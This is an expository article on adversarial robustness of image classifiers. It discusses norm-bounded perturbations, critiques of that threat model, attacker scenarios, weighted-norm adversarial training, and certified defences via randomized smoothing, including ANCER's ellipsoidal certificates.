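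Suppose an attacker may make any change that leaves a bird recognisable. If every change in a small ball keeps it recognisable, the attacker can use all of them, so a classifier that fails inside the ball also fails against this attacker, whether or not the changes are visible. By this standard, the undefended network in Redgrave and Czajka's study is fragile, because it almost always failed at 1/255.

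Fragility also matters even when there is no attacker. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion random cases. A million random tests would have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but a deliberate search for the worst case may find it.

The argument is weaker for attackers who cannot edit the file. Someone who puts stickers on a road sign can make large local changes but can't adjust every pixel in the car's camera image by two steps. A classifier could fail on perturbations inside the norm ball and still resist every sticker this attacker could make.

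A classifier's success against perturbations within a norm bound is much less informative than its failure. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, tested Mądry and colleagues' defended digit classifier, which nobody had broken within its L-infinity limit of 0.3. When they changed only background pixels, but by any amount, the classifier got every digit wrong. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also fooled it, after a median of six attempts. People could still read the digits in both cases.

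Mangal and colleagues are more hopeful and cite studies in which training against norm-bounded attacks also improved resistance to others. The benefit seems to depend on the norm. In Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments, training on L2 attacks carried over to other attacks much better than training on L-infinity attacks did.

### A precise test problem

Carlini and colleagues argue that a claim about a defence is scientific only if an experiment could contradict it. If a paper claims robustness to L2 changes of up to 1.5, one successful attack of length 1.4 refutes the claim, whereas a claim of robustness to "small changes" is too vague to test. An attack of length 3 may show that the defence has little practical use, but it doesn't refute the claim about changes of up to 1.5.

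Robustness within a norm ball is precisely defined but still hard to test, because finding the worst perturbation exactly takes too long for large networks. Researchers therefore rely on attacks that may miss it. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences that later proved less robust than their inventors had reported. The precise definition helped critics show this. Certificates avoid the risk of missing the worst perturbation by covering the whole ball.

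Mangal and colleagues say that a proof also needs a formal definition of which images count as similar, and that no formula captures similarity of meaning. A second neural network could measure similarity, but an attacker might fool it and the classifier together. Kettunen and colleagues' attacks on LPIPS, which uses a neural network to measure similarity, show that such measures can be fooled.

This is a good reason to define the allowed changes by a formula, but the formula need not be a pixel norm. "All rotations of up to 3 degrees" is just as exact. Mangal and colleagues themselves mention work that sets limits on the angle of rotation instead of on pixel changes. Mądry and colleagues' training method also works with any set of allowed changes. If S is that set, it chooses the network's weights to minimise the average over training images of

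max L(x + δ, y), over all δ in S,

where L measures the network's error on image x with label y. Nothing in this formula requires S to be a cube or a sphere.

### A stand-in for human vision

Mądry and colleagues also used the norm as a stand-in for perception. They write that they chose the allowed changes to capture perceptual similarity, and that finding better notions of it is an important direction for research. Sen and colleagues dispute this use of norms. Their measurements support the objection, because none of the pixel norms they tested had a constant value at the threshold of visibility.

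Göpfert and colleagues accept that no norm matches human perception, but consider robustness under a norm a reasonable lower bound for robustness to changes people can't see. The lower bound actually applies to the attack's success rate. If every change in the norm ball is invisible, and an attacker limited to the ball can fool a classifier on 60% of images, then an attacker who can use any invisible change can fool it on at least 60%.

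The ball then only has to fit inside the invisible region, whatever that region's shape. For the bird photographs, a limit of 1/255 nearly meets this condition, but 8/255 does not. A limit that meets it must therefore be small, and it will exclude most of the invisible changes.

### Who needs an invisible attack?

Even a perfect measure of visibility would describe the limits on only a few of the attackers that Gilmer and colleagues considered. They took five sets of rules that might bind an attacker and looked for real products and services where each set would apply.

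| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given image with no detectable change | None found |
| A given image with its content preserved | Pirated stream of a boxing match |
| Anything that looks unsuspicious | Disguised face at a guarded entrance |
| Anything that carries a certain message or function | Spam or malware |
| Anything at all | Fake face to unlock a stolen phone |

Viewers of a pirated match want to watch it, so they put up with obvious cropping or a wide border. An attacker who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over, which takes no knowledge of neural networks.

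Attackers can sometimes succeed without changing the image at all. Gilmer and colleagues point out that most defence papers assume the attacker starts from a random test image, and some of those images are already misclassified. Defences that lower accuracy on clean images add to these errors.

Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagreed with part of this argument. He thought researchers should weigh errors by how often a system will face an attacker. In one published comparison, a defence was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

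The same calculation for Redgrave and Czajka's bird classifiers gives a much higher figure. If attackers alter a share q of the images by up to 1/255, the undefended network (left) and the conventionally defended one (right) do equally well when

73.7(1 − q) + 0.15q = 34.6(1 − q) + 27.8q,

which gives q ≈ 0.59. Judged by accuracy alone, the defended network is better only if attackers alter more than 59% of the pictures. A system where one attacked image could cause great harm might justify the defence at a lower rate.

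The main reply to Gilmer and colleagues is that some systems have a human inspector. Sen and colleagues have such systems in mind when they warn about changes that exceed the norm bound but are invisible to people. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a subtle attack may be easier to deny or may go undetected for longer, but they consider subtlety an advantage to the attacker, not a requirement.

How much invisibility helps an attacker depends on what the inspector does. If a guard compares each visitor's face with the photograph that the computer matched, an invisible change to the camera image won't hide a wrong match. A driver could alter a licence plate so that a traffic camera misreads it, but a person who checks the photograph can still read the real number. Invisibility is most useful when people see the image and would report tampering but don't check the computer's answer. They usually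 have no original to compare it with, so the attacker only needs a picture that looks normal.

Borji rejects the reply altogether, because a system that verifies millions of faces can't have someone inspect each one, and an attacker can wait until nobody is watching. This objection holds for fully automated systems, but not necessarily for systems that send a sample of images, or the doubtful ones, to a person. Mangal and colleagues suggest, for example, that a classifier with certificates could send every image it cannot certify to a person to check.

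### Training with unequal limits

To allow larger changes in some directions than in others, a defender can replace ‖δ‖ ≤ ε with ‖Ωδ‖ ≤ ε, where Ω is a matrix of weights. Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021) train classifiers with this weighted bound in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*. At each step, the program searches for the most damaging perturbation, scales it down if ‖Ωδ‖ exceeds ε, and trains the classifier on the result.

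For the two-pixel viewer with M = diag(100, 1), the weights Ω = diag(10, 1) and a limit of 1 allow changes of up to 0.1 to the first pixel and 1 to the second. Under the L2 norm, the allowed changes are exactly those the viewer can't see. In general, ‖Ωδ‖₂² = δᵀΩᵀΩδ, so a defender can use any local metric M by choosing Ω so that ΩᵀΩ = M.

Erdemir and colleagues take their weights from data and expert knowledge instead of human vision. One version uses the inverse of the data's covariance matrix as M, which sets tight limits in directions where real examples vary little. Others allow larger changes to the features that most affect the classifier's output, or allow changes only to features an attacker can alter.

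They tested these choices on malware, credit applications and spam accounts, where visibility is irrelevant. Each Windows malware file had 2,381 features, and the researchers set the limits so that perturbations had about the same average L2 size for every method. Every set of unequal weights protected better than equal weights against attacks that modified real malware files. This supports matching the limits to the attacker, but it doesn't show that weights based on human vision would protect an image classifier.

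### Certifying ellipsoids

Randomized smoothing can also use different amounts of noise for different colour values. If value i receives noise with standard deviation σᵢ, the condition for a safe change becomes

√(Σ δᵢ²/σᵢ²) ≤ ½·[z(p₁) − z(p₂)].

The safe region is now an ellipsoid that extends furthest along the values with the most noise. Suppose the right-hand side is 2 for an image with two pixels. With noise levels of 0.05 and 0.5, the certified region extends to changes of 0.1 in the first pixel and 1 in the second, and it exactly matches the two-pixel viewer's invisible region. Swapping the noise levels gives an ellipse of the same area, but it covers only about 13% of the invisible region and includes changes to the first pixel of up to ten times the visibility threshold.

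ANCER, the method Eiras and colleagues propose, chooses the noise levels separately for each image. It first finds the largest ball it can certify, then looks for the largest-volume ellipsoid whose shortest axis is at least as long as the ball's radius. The search uses only the classifier's outputs, so the ellipsoid is long in directions where the classifier's output stays the same, whether or not people can see changes in those directions. The study involved no human subjects.

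The table shows results for one type of network on CIFAR-10. The proxy radius is the geometric mean of the ellipsoid's half-axes, and for a ball it equals the ordinary radius.

| Method | Correct and certified at L2 radius 0.5 | Average L2 radius | Average proxy radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same noise for every image | 51% | 0.722 | 0.722 |
| Best ball for each image | 62% | 1.117 | 1.117 |
| ANCER | 77% | 1.449 | 1.772 |

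On average, even the largest ball inside the ellipsoid is bigger than the ball the simpler search found. This is possible because different noise produces a different smoothed classifier.

An image with ANCER's average values has a proxy radius 22% greater than its L2 radius. In 3,072 dimensions, that difference gives the ellipsoid about 10²⁶⁸ times the volume of the ball inside it, so volume is a poor guide to how much the shape has changed. A typical axis is only slightly longer than the shortest one, although a few could be much longer. For comparison, Berardino and colleagues' observer had a threshold about 380 times as high in the least visible direction as in the most visible one.

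The axes of ANCER's ellipsoids also have to line up with individual colour values, which keeps the calculation fast. The ellipsoids can allow more change in foliage than in the sky, as masking would suggest. But the formula squares each change and so ignores its sign, which means a faint brightening of the whole picture gets the same size as static that moves every value by the same amount, up or down at random. A metric based on human vision would need terms that link neighbouring pixels. Eiras and colleagues' proof allows such terms, but their experiments did not include them.

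Choosing the noise separately for each image creates another difficulty, because an attacked copy of a photograph would get its own noise levels, and so a slightly different classifier from the one the original's certificate covers. ANCER deals with this by keeping earlier certified regions in memory and comparing each new image with them. The comparisons take longer as the memory fills, and Eiras and colleagues recommend the method for offline use. Noise levels based on a viewer's local metric would raise the same problem, since that metric also changes from image to image.

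Later work has continued to adapt the noise to the classifier. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) presents a more general method with unequal noise, and its stated motivation is that input features differ in importance.

### How researchers word their claims

Some researchers limited their claims early on. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018) acknowledges that other kinds of attack exist and restricts its results to norm-bounded attacks. The RobustBench leaderboard ranks classifiers by accuracy under attacks limited to a stated norm and budget.

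Attack papers from 2025 and 2026 are less consistent. Khanmohammadi et al. disclaim invisibility outright. Zhao et al. and Eddoubi et al. use the word "imperceptible" early in their papers but are more cautious later.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, warn that calling certificates "guaranteed" can create a security risk, because users may expect more protection than the proof provides. A user who hears that an image classifier is "guaranteed robust to imperceptible changes" could reasonably expect it to cope with slightly dimmer light. The CIFAR-10 certificate above does not guarantee that, and about half of the test images have no certificate at all.

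Göpfert and colleagues recommend reporting robustness as a curve over all radii instead of a single number. For the network with ordinary smoothing, the curve would include 86% correct at a radius of 0, 71% correct and certified at 0.25, and 51% at 0.5. Readers can choose the radius that suits the attacker they face. They would still need a separate curve for each norm, and they would need visibility thresholds for their own images to know which changes within that radius people can see.
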